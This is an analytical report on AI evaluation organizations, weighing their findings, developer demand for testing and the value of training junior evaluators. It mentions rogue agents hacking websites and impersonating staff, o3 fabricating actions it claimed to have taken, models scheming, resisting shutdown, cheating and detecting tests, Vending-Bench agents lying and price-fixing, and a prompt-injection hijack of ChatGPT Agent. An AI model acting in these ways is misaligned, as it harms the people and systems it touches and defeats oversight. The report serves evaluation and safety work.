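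Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes how Docent found a likely cause in under an hour. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher. This comparison excludes the longest tasks, so it doesn't prove that the newer model would do better with unlimited time. It does show that the leaderboard was partly measuring how each model handled an undisclosed time limit.

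The argument about saturation applies differently to a tool like this. METR or Apollo Research might learn little from one more test, but a tool can make all of their existing tests more informative. Counting only an organization's own findings would leave out that value.

The people who built it were mostly experienced. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, also leads an academic safety group at Berkeley, and co-founder Sarah Schwettmann had already started two nonprofits. The technical staff included former start-up founders and Google DeepMind researchers. Transluce said that it often competed with the top AI companies to hire people, so its staff would have had good offers elsewhere. In the earlier sum, Transluce has a high F, the value of its findings, but probably also a high O, the value of the safety work its staff would otherwise have done. It is strong evidence against the claim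 that later findings were worthless, but a poor example of an organization that training alone would justify.

### Smaller and borderline cases

Andon Labs, the borderline case from 2023, comes closest to Transluce in influence. Anthropic followed up on Vending-Bench by running a real shop with the company, and other researchers built at least five more simulated shops. People clearly used the work, but it is harder to say whether it made any model safer. The Arena version exposed lying and price-fixing that developers could try to train away.

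Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests what models can do in cyberattacks. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named Irregular, METR and Apollo Research as outside testers of o3. OpenAI later approved the publication of Irregular's assessment of GPT-5, so a developer has wanted its results at least twice. But OpenAI has not named a decision that the results changed, and outsiders could not easily tell if a paid test had only confirmed what the company already believed.

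Campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, have used Palisade Research's report on models that resist being shut down. They now rarely use results from METR or Apollo Research. A group of about six people can evidently reach the public with a striking result, but campaigners' use of the report doesn't show whether the experiment was sound.

AVERI has produced more ideas for auditing than findings about models. Its launch paper, with more than 30 co-authors, proposes four levels of assurance. The first resembles the limited outside testing that developers already commission, while the fourth would be strong enough to support an international treaty. Brundage describes BenchRisk, a colleague's method for rating the quality of benchmarks. An auditor could use it to vouch for a company's private tests without publishing them.

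Some of AVERI's staff helped write AEF-1, a standard for the access and independence that outside evaluators should have. Transluce plans to use the standard to document its working conditions at OpenAI. But Transluce helped create the standard, so this is little evidence that anyone else wants it. Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard".

The best-documented contribution of EquiStamp, a testing company, is a test it has found hard to build. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do that responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to buy information about the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, compared with $1 million to run the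 five-person organization in the earlier example for a year.

These cases are too few to average, and judging each organization by its best-known work makes the group look stronger than it is. People are also less likely to hear of organizations that published nothing useful.

### How much repeated earlier work

Before Transluce, other researchers had documented rogue agents attacking RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and coordinating through a public wiki. METR had investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the websites in the September report had already appeared in the work on the wiki. Cable and colleagues discovered that agents had tried to break into these websites, and moved the start of the known activity back by about two months, to 6 March.

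The records were public and several groups were already looking for rogue agents, so somebody else would probably have found the attempted break-ins eventually. Transluce's finding is therefore valuable partly because it came in September rather than, say, December. A few months may matter a good deal while agents are still active. For the theory of saturation, though, an early finding matters less than one that nobody else would have made.

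The testing of o3 gives a second comparison. Before OpenAI released the model, Transluce found that it persistently made up actions it claimed to have taken for users. OpenAI says it also gave early versions to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British institutes. Apollo Research had already been studying deception and, according to its *Scheming research* page, reported in December 2024 that several leading models would scheme when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Transluce's result also concerned deception, but in ordinary requests, and someone who had read only the earlier work would not have known that o3 made up actions.

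By late 2026 the overlap was partly deliberate. OpenAI gave four outside groups related but separate questions. Among them, Apollo Research would look for models that covertly worked against their developers, METR would look for bad behaviour during one large training run, and Transluce would assess OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research and METR can check each other this way, but another group with the same question and evidence would add less.

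### The demand for evaluators in 2026

Developers and governments wanted more outside testing in 2026 than evaluators could deliver. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release. Many had to share a single usage-capped connection with other testers, so they could not run large tests in the time they had. Computing costs were rising as benchmarks grew. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said models were also cheating more and noticing when someone was testing them.

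More evaluators would ease few of these problems. If three organizations share a connection that allows 30,000 requests a day, each can send 10,000, but adding a fourth reduces that to 7,500. Chan attributed the short windows and limited access to developers granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A new organization could help by bringing its own computing power or a cheaper method, but adding one would not in itself give evaluators more time with a model.

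Demand became more concrete on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements for staff from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company for a time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work would also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, so government pressure was part of the reason.

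Two of the four, Transluce and Goodfire, were founded in 2024, which is good evidence that a later organization could become useful to a developer within about two years. But Goodfire is an interpretability company, and its work at OpenAI differs from that of the other three. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi thought this looked much like contract work. Of the two later organizations, therefore, only Transluce has a clear evaluator's role.

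Its first assessment is also small. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December. The staff will see a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, along with the models' written reasoning and many records from training and tests. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve each staff member who takes part. Transluce cannot publish results about internal models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full version.

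Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Critics thought the arrangement fell short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could choose which staff the assessors spoke to and set different terms for each group. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi welcomed the assessments but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

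### Would more juniors have helped?

Developers and auditors mostly want experienced people. Apollo Research is sending a team of six, nearly a third of the staff it had on the 2025 list, to OpenAI for four months. OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Brundage's ideal audit team would combine people from an accounting firm, a company that tests computer security, a safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. Kahn points out that few people know both the technical and the governance side, and that companies facing audits often hire them away.

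The shortage of experienced evaluators is a reason to train more, but another organization full of beginners might not do so. In the short run, it could worsen the shortage, since an experienced evaluator who leaves to supervise beginners can't be sent to a developer. METR had trouble finding researchers in 2026 despite ample money, which suggests that this loss would matter.

Juniors can still do work that frees up their seniors' time. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack seems to be a good example. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research had more records than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents often missed details or were confidently wrong. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI analysis was very credulous and often swayed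 by the rogue agents' own reasoning. A few careful beginners could have read records and checked the agents' conclusions.

Twenty trained juniors could not have helped investigate OpenAI unless the company let them in. It allowed three researchers into its offices for a total of six days and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although its agents had been hacking into systems for two months. The juniors might have been more useful to Transluce, which welcomed volunteers and whose records were public.

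The case for training juniors in 2026 therefore depends on how much access and work a donor expects evaluators to have by about 2028. If developers grant more access and laws create steady work for auditors, people who started in 2026 could be experienced enough to meet the demand. If access stays scarce, the field may have too little work for the evaluators it has trained.

More evaluators can also cause harm. In October 2026 agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff in three episodes involving another company, Trajectory Labs, during an outside evaluation of a model's alignment. No one gained access to private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Powerful agents can do damage during a test as well as after release, and an inexperienced team may be slower to notice. Organizations that let beginners run agents on the open internet need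 someone senior to design the safeguards, which takes up more of the mentors' time.

### Whether findings change decisions

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI argue that evaluation findings usually lead to no action. They say a test prevents harm only if somebody must respond to a bad result, and they knew of no outside evaluation that had blocked or even delayed a model. They also believe that evaluations draw money and talent away from the effort to pass binding laws. They add that testing puts the burden on the public to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe.

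Developers sometimes act on findings even when no rule requires it. In the best-measured example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an early evaluation organization, built tests for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some serious failures remained, and part of the drop may have come from the models getting better at recognizing a test. But without a way to measure covert actions, nobody could have told whether the training worked.

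Government testers have had a similar effect on security. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The center's staff at first thought attackers could not exploit them, but then combined them with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through the material it reads, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives this as an example of how voluntary testing improved its products.

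Outside reviewers also changed how OpenAI assessed gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the computing facilities to repeat this, so the company asked reviewers to criticize its method instead. It changed the final procedure after their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

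These examples contradict the claim that evaluations never change anything. They don't fully settle the critics' objection, because in each case OpenAI was fixing a flaw or improving a test, which also serves its own interests. A finding that cost the company money, such as by leading it to cancel a profitable product, would be stronger evidence. The examples are also OpenAI's own choices, and they come mostly from early or government evaluators. The clearest response to the later organizations' findings is still OpenAI's contact with the Canadian government and the UN after the work on rogue agents.

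Defenders of evaluations also reply that rules are arriving. They point to the European Union's AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and say that evaluators helped to shape such laws. The European code of practice tells developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to give outside evaluators free access, as Kahn explains, though the Act itself does not explicitly require audits of a company's evaluations. Letting evaluators test a model does not oblige its developer to withdraw it after a bad result, so the critics' main point still partly holds.

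The defenders also say that lawmakers find it easier to require a test if competent people already know how to run it. This is close to a training argument. It implies that an organization whose findings everyone ignores today could still be worth having, because its staff would be ready when a law passes. But a few good organizations would be enough to show lawmakers that the tests are practical. After that, the number of evaluators should depend on how much work the law creates.

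### The political support that evaluations need

Leicht describes two kinds of government support that evaluations need. Governments can use the results, for example by making a model's release conditional on them, and they can pay for the work through grants and contracts. Customers' payments can sustain commercial tests of whether a product works, but usually not tests for rare or future dangers, which few customers want to buy. Transluce already gets some government funding through a contract with the EU AI Office, but earned income of all sorts made up only about a fifth of its funding when it made its appeal.

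Leicht, writing when OpenAI's o1 was new, saw four threats to this support. One is that evaluators and the people who lobby for mandatory evaluations often share funders, so opponents can say the lobbyists are creating jobs for their friends. The later organizations still have this problem. AVERI promotes auditing, and one of its donors is an insurer that writes AI standards and wants audits to check compliance with them. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses that stay out of politics, with government institutes and civil society groups deciding what to order from them.

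He also worries that evaluators have an incentive to produce frightening results about what a model can do. Journalists like such results, and so do developers, since a model that could plot against its makers sounds impressive. How often a model misbehaves in normal use may matter more but gets less attention. The temptation must be strong for a young organization that needs publicity to raise money. Transluce's o3 result is encouraging because it drew wide coverage even though it was about everyday dishonesty.

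People also interpret the same result in opposite ways. If a model schemes after researchers tell it to pursue a goal at any cost, worried readers see proof of danger, while sceptics see a model following instructions. Leicht suggests putting more weight on tendencies and on how much real harm a capability could cause. The agents on urlquery.net are harder to dismiss because they apparently tried to break into websites while doing routine research, and nobody had set up the situation to tempt them.

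His last concern is that people get used to ignoring alarming results. If a developer releases a model after evaluators publish a worrying finding and nothing bad happens, sceptics can cite the episode next time. More evaluations would then make each one less persuasive. Leicht wants evaluators to give a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and to state whether their concern is about this model or later ones. A new organization would find that difficult because it would have to advise against a release while depending on the developer for access to the next model. A team of juniors would also have little reputation to protect it if the developer objected.

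## How quickly a beginner can contribute: guides and job advertisements

An organization gains more from training a junior evaluator if useful work starts within weeks. Someone who stays for two years does 22 months of useful work if they take two months to become useful, but only 12 months if they take a year.

In a January 2024 guide, Apollo Research wrote that evaluations require less background knowledge than many other fields, so people can make meaningful contributions from very early on. It gave no number of weeks or months. Ramp-up time measures how long a newcomer takes to contribute independently, and a meaningful contribution can be much smaller than an independent one. For example, a newcomer who reads records of an agent's work and marks its mistakes may be useful in the first week, but somebody else has chosen the test and decided what counts as a mistake, and will interpret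 the totals.

### What an evaluator has to learn

Most of the skills on Apollo Research's list are ways to get a language model to do something. The simplest is prompting, or wording a request so that the model performs as well as it can. Evaluators who do this badly may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has. They also need to know how to get past a model's trained refusals. Evaluators fine-tune models, training them further on chosen examples, because a malicious user could do the same, for instance to remove a model's safeguards. They also build agents like the ones in Vending-Bench by writing the software around the model.

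The list also includes ordinary software engineering and experimental design. An evaluator has to measure the intended property and rule out other explanations for the result. Apollo Research adds a feeling for how models behave, which comes from hours of playing with them. Its staff found this hard to write down or pass on to people with less experience, so a mentor can do little to shorten that part of the training.

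Apollo Research stresses that people can contribute before they have mastered any of this. Many newcomers to AI safety will also know some of it already. A programmer with ten years' experience may need to learn only about models and experiments, while a recent graduate may need to learn nearly everything, so a single estimate of how long beginners take to get up to speed isn't very useful.

### Why the early start may not last

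Apollo Research thought beginners could contribute early because the field was new. Many simple questions were still unanswered, and it was fairly obvious how to test them. Progress depended mostly on running experiments quickly, which suited energetic generalists. Apollo also predicted in the guide that evaluators would specialize as the field matured. It suggested that the most important evidence about safety might come from a few well-designed experiments that take weeks or months of thought.

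This reasoning applies best to 2023 and 2024, when METR and Apollo Research were building their first teams. It is weaker for an organization founded in 2025, especially if research saturation is real. When others have already done the easy projects, a beginner has to do a harder one to contribute anything new.

Later hiring fits the forecast. At the end of 2025, Apollo Research was recruiting research scientists, an engineer to run evaluations on the major developers' models every couple of weeks, software engineers for its internal tools, a national security specialist and a lawyer. In August 2026, METR advertised a cyberforensics post, as it had begun placing researchers inside frontier developers to investigate incidents (METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*). Some of this specialization comes from teams growing and dividing up their work.

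Progress in AI also makes the beginner's first tasks less valuable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR reported in November 2026 that it had asked AI models to design new evaluations and that its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models were much better at coding, which is a large part of what a beginner could contribute first. But AI can also help people learn to program faster, as Apollo Research noted in 2024, so beginners may reach the design work sooner.

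### A first project, step by step

Apollo Research advises beginners to measure something and then keep improving the measurement. The first step is to choose an interesting property, such as how often a chatbot claims to have run code when it has no way to do so. The second is to play with the model. In this example, a beginner might spend an afternoon asking for difficult calculations, see a few false claims, and get a rough idea of which questions produce them.

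The beginner then runs a formal test by writing 200 questions, asking them all under the same conditions, and using a second model to flag every answer containing a claim to have run code. The second model flags 30 answers, or 15%. A competent programmer could get this far with little help.

The fourth step is to look for weaknesses, and here a beginner probably needs a supervisor most. The second model may have flagged answers containing the words "I calculated", which could mean only that the chatbot worked through the sum in writing. If half of the flagged answers are like this, the true figure is 7.5%. The chatbot may also have mistakenly answered as if it could run code, since many chatbots can, in which case the test would measure confusion as well as dishonesty. A supervisor who has seen similar tests go wrong would suggest reading the flagged answers by hand and adding a version of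 the test that tells the chatbot it has no tools. A beginner working alone might think of neither check and publish the 15% figure.

The last steps are to refine the test and repeat the process until the result is sound. Deciding when to stop and which property to measure takes judgement, because even a careful measurement is useful only as practice if nobody needs the result.

Apollo Research thinks the project is more likely to succeed with some mentoring, but that people can do good work entirely without it. It does not specify which steps need a mentor. It reports that researchers often respond to newcomers who send them a good proposal. Hobbhahn, who led the writing of the guide, strongly recommends starting with a project like this instead of studying general skills first, partly because people quickly find out whether they enjoy the work.

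### Interpretability is also quick to start

A short learning period gives evaluation organizations an advantage as training grounds only if other safety work takes much longer to learn. Interpretability may take longer because it requires more mathematics, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also mentors MATS fellows, thinks people can teach themselves that too. Experiments give quick results without much computing power, and there is plenty of teaching material.

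Nanda advises learners who already know some programming and machine learning to spend at most a month on the basics, including linear algebra and coding a small language model from scratch. They then spend two to four weeks on practice projects of one to five days each, before moving to sprints of a week or two and continuing with the projects that go well. On this schedule, a learner starts serious attempts at research within about two months. An evaluator can skip most of the mathematics, but the few weeks this might save are a small difference for someone who stays in the job for two years.

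Nanda also distinguishes skills by how soon a learner gets feedback. A person can often find out within minutes or hours that an experiment is faulty, but it takes weeks to learn whether abandoning a project was right and months to learn whether a research idea was good. The same seems true of evaluations. In the chatbot example, the beginner soon sees whether the code runs but may wait a long time to discover whether anyone needed the measurement. In both fields, people can learn to run experiments quickly but will take much longer to lead research.

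Nanda's schedule and Apollo Research's guide are advice from people who want to attract newcomers to their own field, and neither records how long trainees took.

### Skills that carry over

Much of what an evaluator learns is useful elsewhere in AI safety. Researchers in AI control build agents and test whether the agents can get around safeguards, which requires similar programming and experimental skills. People who train models to behave better need to know fine-tuning and need evaluations to find out whether the training worked. Even interpretability research can begin by studying a model's behaviour. Nanda recommends talking to a model and varying the prompt before looking inside it, and a project he supervised on apparent self-preservation in models never needed anything more complicated.

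The British institute maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Apollo Research recommends it and METR (2026) also uses it, so someone who has learned Inspect could use it at any of the three.

Evaluation work prepares people less well for research that depends on advanced mathematics or on theories about AI systems that don't exist yet. Intuition about how one model behaves loses value when the developer replaces that model. Companies that make AI more capable also want people who can build agents and fine-tune models.

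### What METR has asked for since 2023

At the end of 2023, METR was willing to hire beginners, as an employer should be if it expects them to become useful quickly. Its advertisement *Research Assistant*, with a deadline of 3 January 2024, offered $108,000 a year for full-time remote work. Assistants would read records of agents attempting complex tasks, note the agents' mistakes, build new tasks and test improvements to the agents. Applicants needed a good understanding of language models, strong scripting skills and the patience to review large amounts of data by hand. METR did not ask for a degree or a minimum amount of experience.

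Around the same time, METR wrote that many of its research assistants from earlier that year were now full-time researchers. This is the best evidence in the advertisements for a short ramp-up, since the change took less than a year. But METR gave no number, and the organization was small enough that "many" could mean three or four people. METR also valued the assistant job as a way for both sides to judge fit. Some assistants may have been able to do research when they arrived and only needed a chance to prove it.

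METR mostly asked more of applicants in its later advertisements. In March 2026, its advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* described people who could turn a confusing question into a useful proposal and notice subtle flaws in a method. By June, METR had raised the salary for the post and was mainly looking for people to run and improve its evaluations.

| Date | Post | Experience requested | Yearly salary |
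|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | METR research assistant | No minimum | $108,000 |
| By May 2024 | METR research engineer | Significant experience of Python or machine learning engineering | $180,000–420,000 |
| By May 2024 | METR research scientist | A major role in at least one machine learning project | $158,000–365,000 |
| By April 2025 | METR machine learning researcher | Strong publication record, or several years of difficult machine learning work | $158,000–276,000 |
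| March 2026 | METR research staff | Experience of carrying out advanced machine learning research | $250,000–450,000 |
| June 2026 | METR technical staff, mainly for running evaluations | Experience of carrying out advanced machine learning research | $285,548–503,116 |

These are different jobs, so the table can't show how far METR raised its requirements for any one of them. The job site Hirebase summarized the 2026 research post as requiring 2 to 10 years of research experience, but METR's own listing doesn't include that figure, so it probably came from Hirebase. METR does state a minimum when it wants one. It asked for eight years' experience in its 2026 advertisement for an infrastructure engineer, and for seven years or the equivalent in *Senior Software Engineer*, which was online by July 2025. A beginner would still struggle to get the research post, because METR wants someone who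 knows how advanced machine learning projects succeed and fail and who can lead large projects from idea to delivery.

Experienced staff can still be new to AI safety. METR treats familiarity with the field as a bonus in an infrastructure engineer, so it could hire someone from an ordinary technology company. Such a person might never have worked in AI safety otherwise, and could probably supervise others sooner than a graduate. An organization can therefore add to the field by attracting senior engineers, although people who make the training argument usually have juniors in mind.

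Standards probably rose partly because evaluations became harder to build. METR wanted to test whether AI could do AI research, and considered the shortage of people with substantial experience of such research its main bottleneck. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete take people. By mid-2026 the measure was close to saturation, according to METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. METR's November update added tasks that take people far longer. A beginner can write a ten-minute task and check the answer, but few beginners could write one that takes an expert a month.

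The people METR now hires to carry out evaluations still do the research assistant's work of running agents on tasks, checking the results and looking for errors in the records. They also manage several evaluations at once and communicate with developers and regulators. Good research judgement is desirable but not required. The lowest salary is more than two and a half times what the assistants earned. METR may have decided that one experienced person who can do the whole job is better value than an assistant who needs a supervisor.

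METR's trial periods have also become much shorter. In 2022 they lasted three months. Research assistants were later offered trials of a few weeks, and by late November 2026 *Careers* said that trials typically lasted about two days. A two-day trial mostly shows what someone can already do, and gives an employer less chance to watch them learn than a three-month one. But short trials are also more convenient for applicants who have jobs, so the change doesn't prove that METR has stopped looking for potential. *Careers* lists budgets for professional development and management coaching, but no training programme for juniors.

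Outsiders have also been able to contribute through contract work and bounties. METR's *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses for completing tasks, so that METR could compare models with people. METR judged applicants on a sample task and didn't require formal credentials. On an older page, METR invited people to try for a bounty and said it might consider the best of them for full-time jobs. Such work lets outsiders show their ability without a large commitment, though it probably involves little teaching.

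An advertisement describes the person an employer hopes to find. METR encourages people to apply even if they are not a perfect fit, so it may have hired someone with much less experience than it requested. It may also have hired nobody. Advertisements don't show what a new employee had learned after a year or who supervised them. Of these documents, only METR's remark about its former assistants describes what happened after hiring, and it concerns METR in 2023, when the organization was at an early stage.

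### Plenty of money, too few people

Barnes complained in August 2026 that METR lacked people rather than money. She told Business Insider that month that METR would ideally be many times larger, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR had about 35 staff. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months, Business Standard reported, or about $2 million per staff member.

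This is hard to reconcile with the idea that beginners become fully useful within a month or so. At $200,000 per trainee, the figure in the earlier example, $10 million would pay for 50 trainees for a year, which is more people than METR employs. METR instead advertised for experienced staff at up to half a million dollars each. The simplest explanation is that trainees would take up more of its researchers' time than it can spare.

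METR may have other reasons for these choices. It handles confidential information from developers, who may not want trainees to see it. It may also fear that people it trains will leave for an AI company, although it describes its salaries as competitive with those of the top developers. If either is the main reason, METR's choices are weak evidence of how long beginners take to learn.

Barnes's statement is consistent with a later organization teaching beginners for a year or two, after which METR could hire them. This would help only if the organization found mentors whom METR could not have hired itself and its trainees did more than repeat simple tests. Otherwise, the trainees might finish without meeting the standard in METR's advertisements.

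### Junior posts in the rest of the field

METR's preference for experienced people appears to be common. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs open on 17 June 2026 at eight AI safety organizations. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Another 46%, about 32 jobs, had senior titles such as director or head of a department. Eleven advertisements stated a minimum number of years of experience, with a median of four. Anthropic, which the snapshot counts separately because most of its jobs are not in safety, had almost the same share of early-career jobs.

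The 6% figure depends on how the snapshot classifies jobs. A post counts as early-career if its title contains a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the employer asks for no more than two years' experience. METR's 2023 research assistant post might not have counted, because METR stated no minimum experience and the examples of qualifying words don't include "assistant". Roughly 33 of the 69 jobs were classed as neither early-career nor senior, and some of these may have been open to beginners. The sample also includes posts such as chief of staff, which have little to do with research.

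Counting jobs on a single day also favours posts that are hard to fill, because they stay open longer. METR posted its 2026 research job on 10 March, and it was still online on 12 June, according to a copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff* on another job site. A junior post that attracts hundreds of applicants might close within two weeks. If an organization advertised ten junior posts a year for two weeks each and ten senior posts for twelve weeks each, an average day would have six times as many senior posts as junior ones, even though it hired equal numbers of both. AIS Hiring Snapshot points out a bias in the other direction, since organizations fill many senior jobs without advertising them. The size of each bias is unknown, so the snapshot is decent evidence that beginners see few openings on a given day and weaker evidence about how many of them get hired in a year.

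It also covers AI safety organizations in general at a single point in time, with no separate figure for evaluation organizations or for those founded since 2024. There is little evidence of junior posts at the later evaluation organizations. Transluce's staff were mostly experienced, and its clearest opening for beginners was volunteering on its incident reports. This is a problem for the training argument, because an organization with no junior posts can train juniors only through volunteering, internships or fellowships.

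Auditing may be even harder for beginners to enter. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills for independent auditing and that training more could take longer than many realize. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly audits of whether developers follow their safety practices, plus independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, one of the later organizations, told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask", but that a strong effort could overcome the difficulties. If such laws pass, evaluators who can run tests will be useful to audit teams fairly soon, but they will need to learn governance before they can lead an audit.

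## What trainees and employers report: surveys and interviews

Nobody appears to have published a survey asking former staff of METR, Apollo Research or later evaluation organizations what they learned there and what they would have done without the job. The closest evidence comes from former fellows, from employers who hire junior researchers, and from people whose careers a large funder considered promising. Fellows and junior evaluators both learn research under supervision, but a fellowship lasts a few months and a job may last years.

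### Where former fellows were working

In 2024 the MATS fellowship surveyed its alumni and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control, and 29% were doing independent alignment research. Together, these two groups made up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people.

The response rate implies that MATS asked about 157 people and that about 85 did not answer. The share of alumni still in the field could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if all 85 had left, to 90%, if none had. People with good news are probably more likely to reply, so 78% may be too high. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a later MATS figure of 80% for alumni who took part before 2025, so those who did not answer may have stayed in the field almost as often as those who did. Both figures come from MATS, which may have used a broader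 definition of safety work for the second.

About 21 of the 72 were doing research without an employer. This fits Hobbhahn's belief that there were more able people than jobs, although some of these researchers may have preferred to work independently. An evaluation organization that hired one of them would not have added a researcher to the field, though colleagues and supervision might have improved the person's work.

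MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 replies, analysed 106 of them, and warned that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer. Even allowing for that bias, the employment figures are hard to use. In the written summary, 50% to 80% or more of each cohort work at AI safety nonprofits or companies. In the table, the range is 83% to 100% for safety organizations and 50% to 100% for frontier developers. Those percentages correspond to about 101 and 86 of the 106 respondents, so at least 81 people must be counted in both columns.

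A member of Anthropic's safety team could belong in both categories, but MATS gives no definition that would settle who does. MATS runs two cohorts a year, and the eighth was in the summer of 2025, so 33 of the 106 respondents had only just finished the programme or were still in it. It is therefore odd that all 18 people in the most recent group appear under frontier developers. Perhaps the column records something other than a job, such as a mentor's employer. Either way, these figures are not placement rates and are not a sound basis for estimating how many junior evaluators would stay in the field.

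The publication figures are a little more informative. Of the 30 respondents from the winter 2024–25 cohort, 22 had published something within a year of the programme, which suggests that people like them can start publishing fairly quickly. But a paper can have many authors, and even a fellow who did most of the work may have relied on a mentor to choose the next step.

### Skills or credentials

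MATS also asked its alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned greater research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24, a mentor's reference 21, and individual support from MATS staff 13. MATS nevertheless concluded that connections and credentials mattered most and that people named skills less often. This holds only if résumés, connections and references are combined into one category, with 75 mentions. But each person could choose several answers, so that total could count the same person more than once, and splitting skill into programming, experimental design and writing might have reversed the result.

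Skills and credentials help the field in different ways. A researcher who has learned to design better experiments will do better work for any employer. A good reference mainly helps an employer choose between applicants. If Apollo Research has one vacancy and two suitable candidates, a reference determines who gets it, but the number of researchers stays the same. If the employer would otherwise leave the post empty because it can't tell whom to trust, the reference adds a researcher.

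Alumni also notice some benefits more easily than others. A fellow knows which mentor's email led to an interview, but can only guess how much they would have learned from three months in another job. Junior evaluators would have the same difficulty if somebody surveyed them.

Much of the alumni's success may come from how MATS chose them. In a May 2024 report for MATS, yams, Jones and colleagues wrote that people usually need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully, but the fellowship's research phase lasted ten weeks. They therefore thought it more reliable to select applicants who were already 90% of the way there than to train even a fast learner from scratch. An evaluation organization that is equally selective could have impressive alumni without teaching them much. METR's recent advertisements suggest it is at least that selective.

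To learn which researchers it had brought into AI safety, MATS asked the 63 fellows of its winter 2023–24 programme how they might otherwise have spent that winter, allowing more than one answer. Independent alignment research without a mentor accounted for 24%, and work at a technology company on something other than alignment for 21%. Fellows in the second group are the most likely to have entered AI safety because of the programme. But the question covered one winter, and some of them might have entered the field the following year anyway.

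Almost half of these fellows were still studying for a degree. An evaluation organization that hires a student may only help someone start a safety career sooner, which is worth much less than adding a researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field.

### Why former staff might credit their employer

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has surveyed people already on promising paths about what had put them there. In late 2020 it invited 242 people to complete a questionnaire that took two or three hours, and offered each $200. Open Philanthropy reports that 217 replied, or about 90%, so people who ignored the invitation can't have distorted the results much.

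The bias came earlier, when the funder chose whom to invite. Its advisers recommended people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, and some of those advisers worked for organizations that the respondents would rate. The respondents included people in biosecurity and community building as well as AI. According to Open Philanthropy, 61% had studied at one of 15 leading universities, and 39% had or were working towards a doctorate.

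Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, describes the results as mainly data about success stories. The survey largely missed people who had started towards this kind of work and turned away, as well as people who might have started under other conditions. Most of the influences dated from 2015 to 2018, before METR or Apollo Research existed. The survey shows what happens when people assess an employer's effect on their own careers, but it can't show whether evaluation jobs work as training.

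OpenAI is the clearest case. Open Philanthropy calculated some results by giving more weight to respondents whose careers it considered more valuable. OpenAI scored much higher in these weighted results, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that working there had increased their positive impact. They may have been right, but they also had an obvious reason to think well of a job they had chosen and still held. Some OpenAI staff left soon afterwards and founded Anthropic, and the survey doesn't show whether they would have given the same answer a year later.

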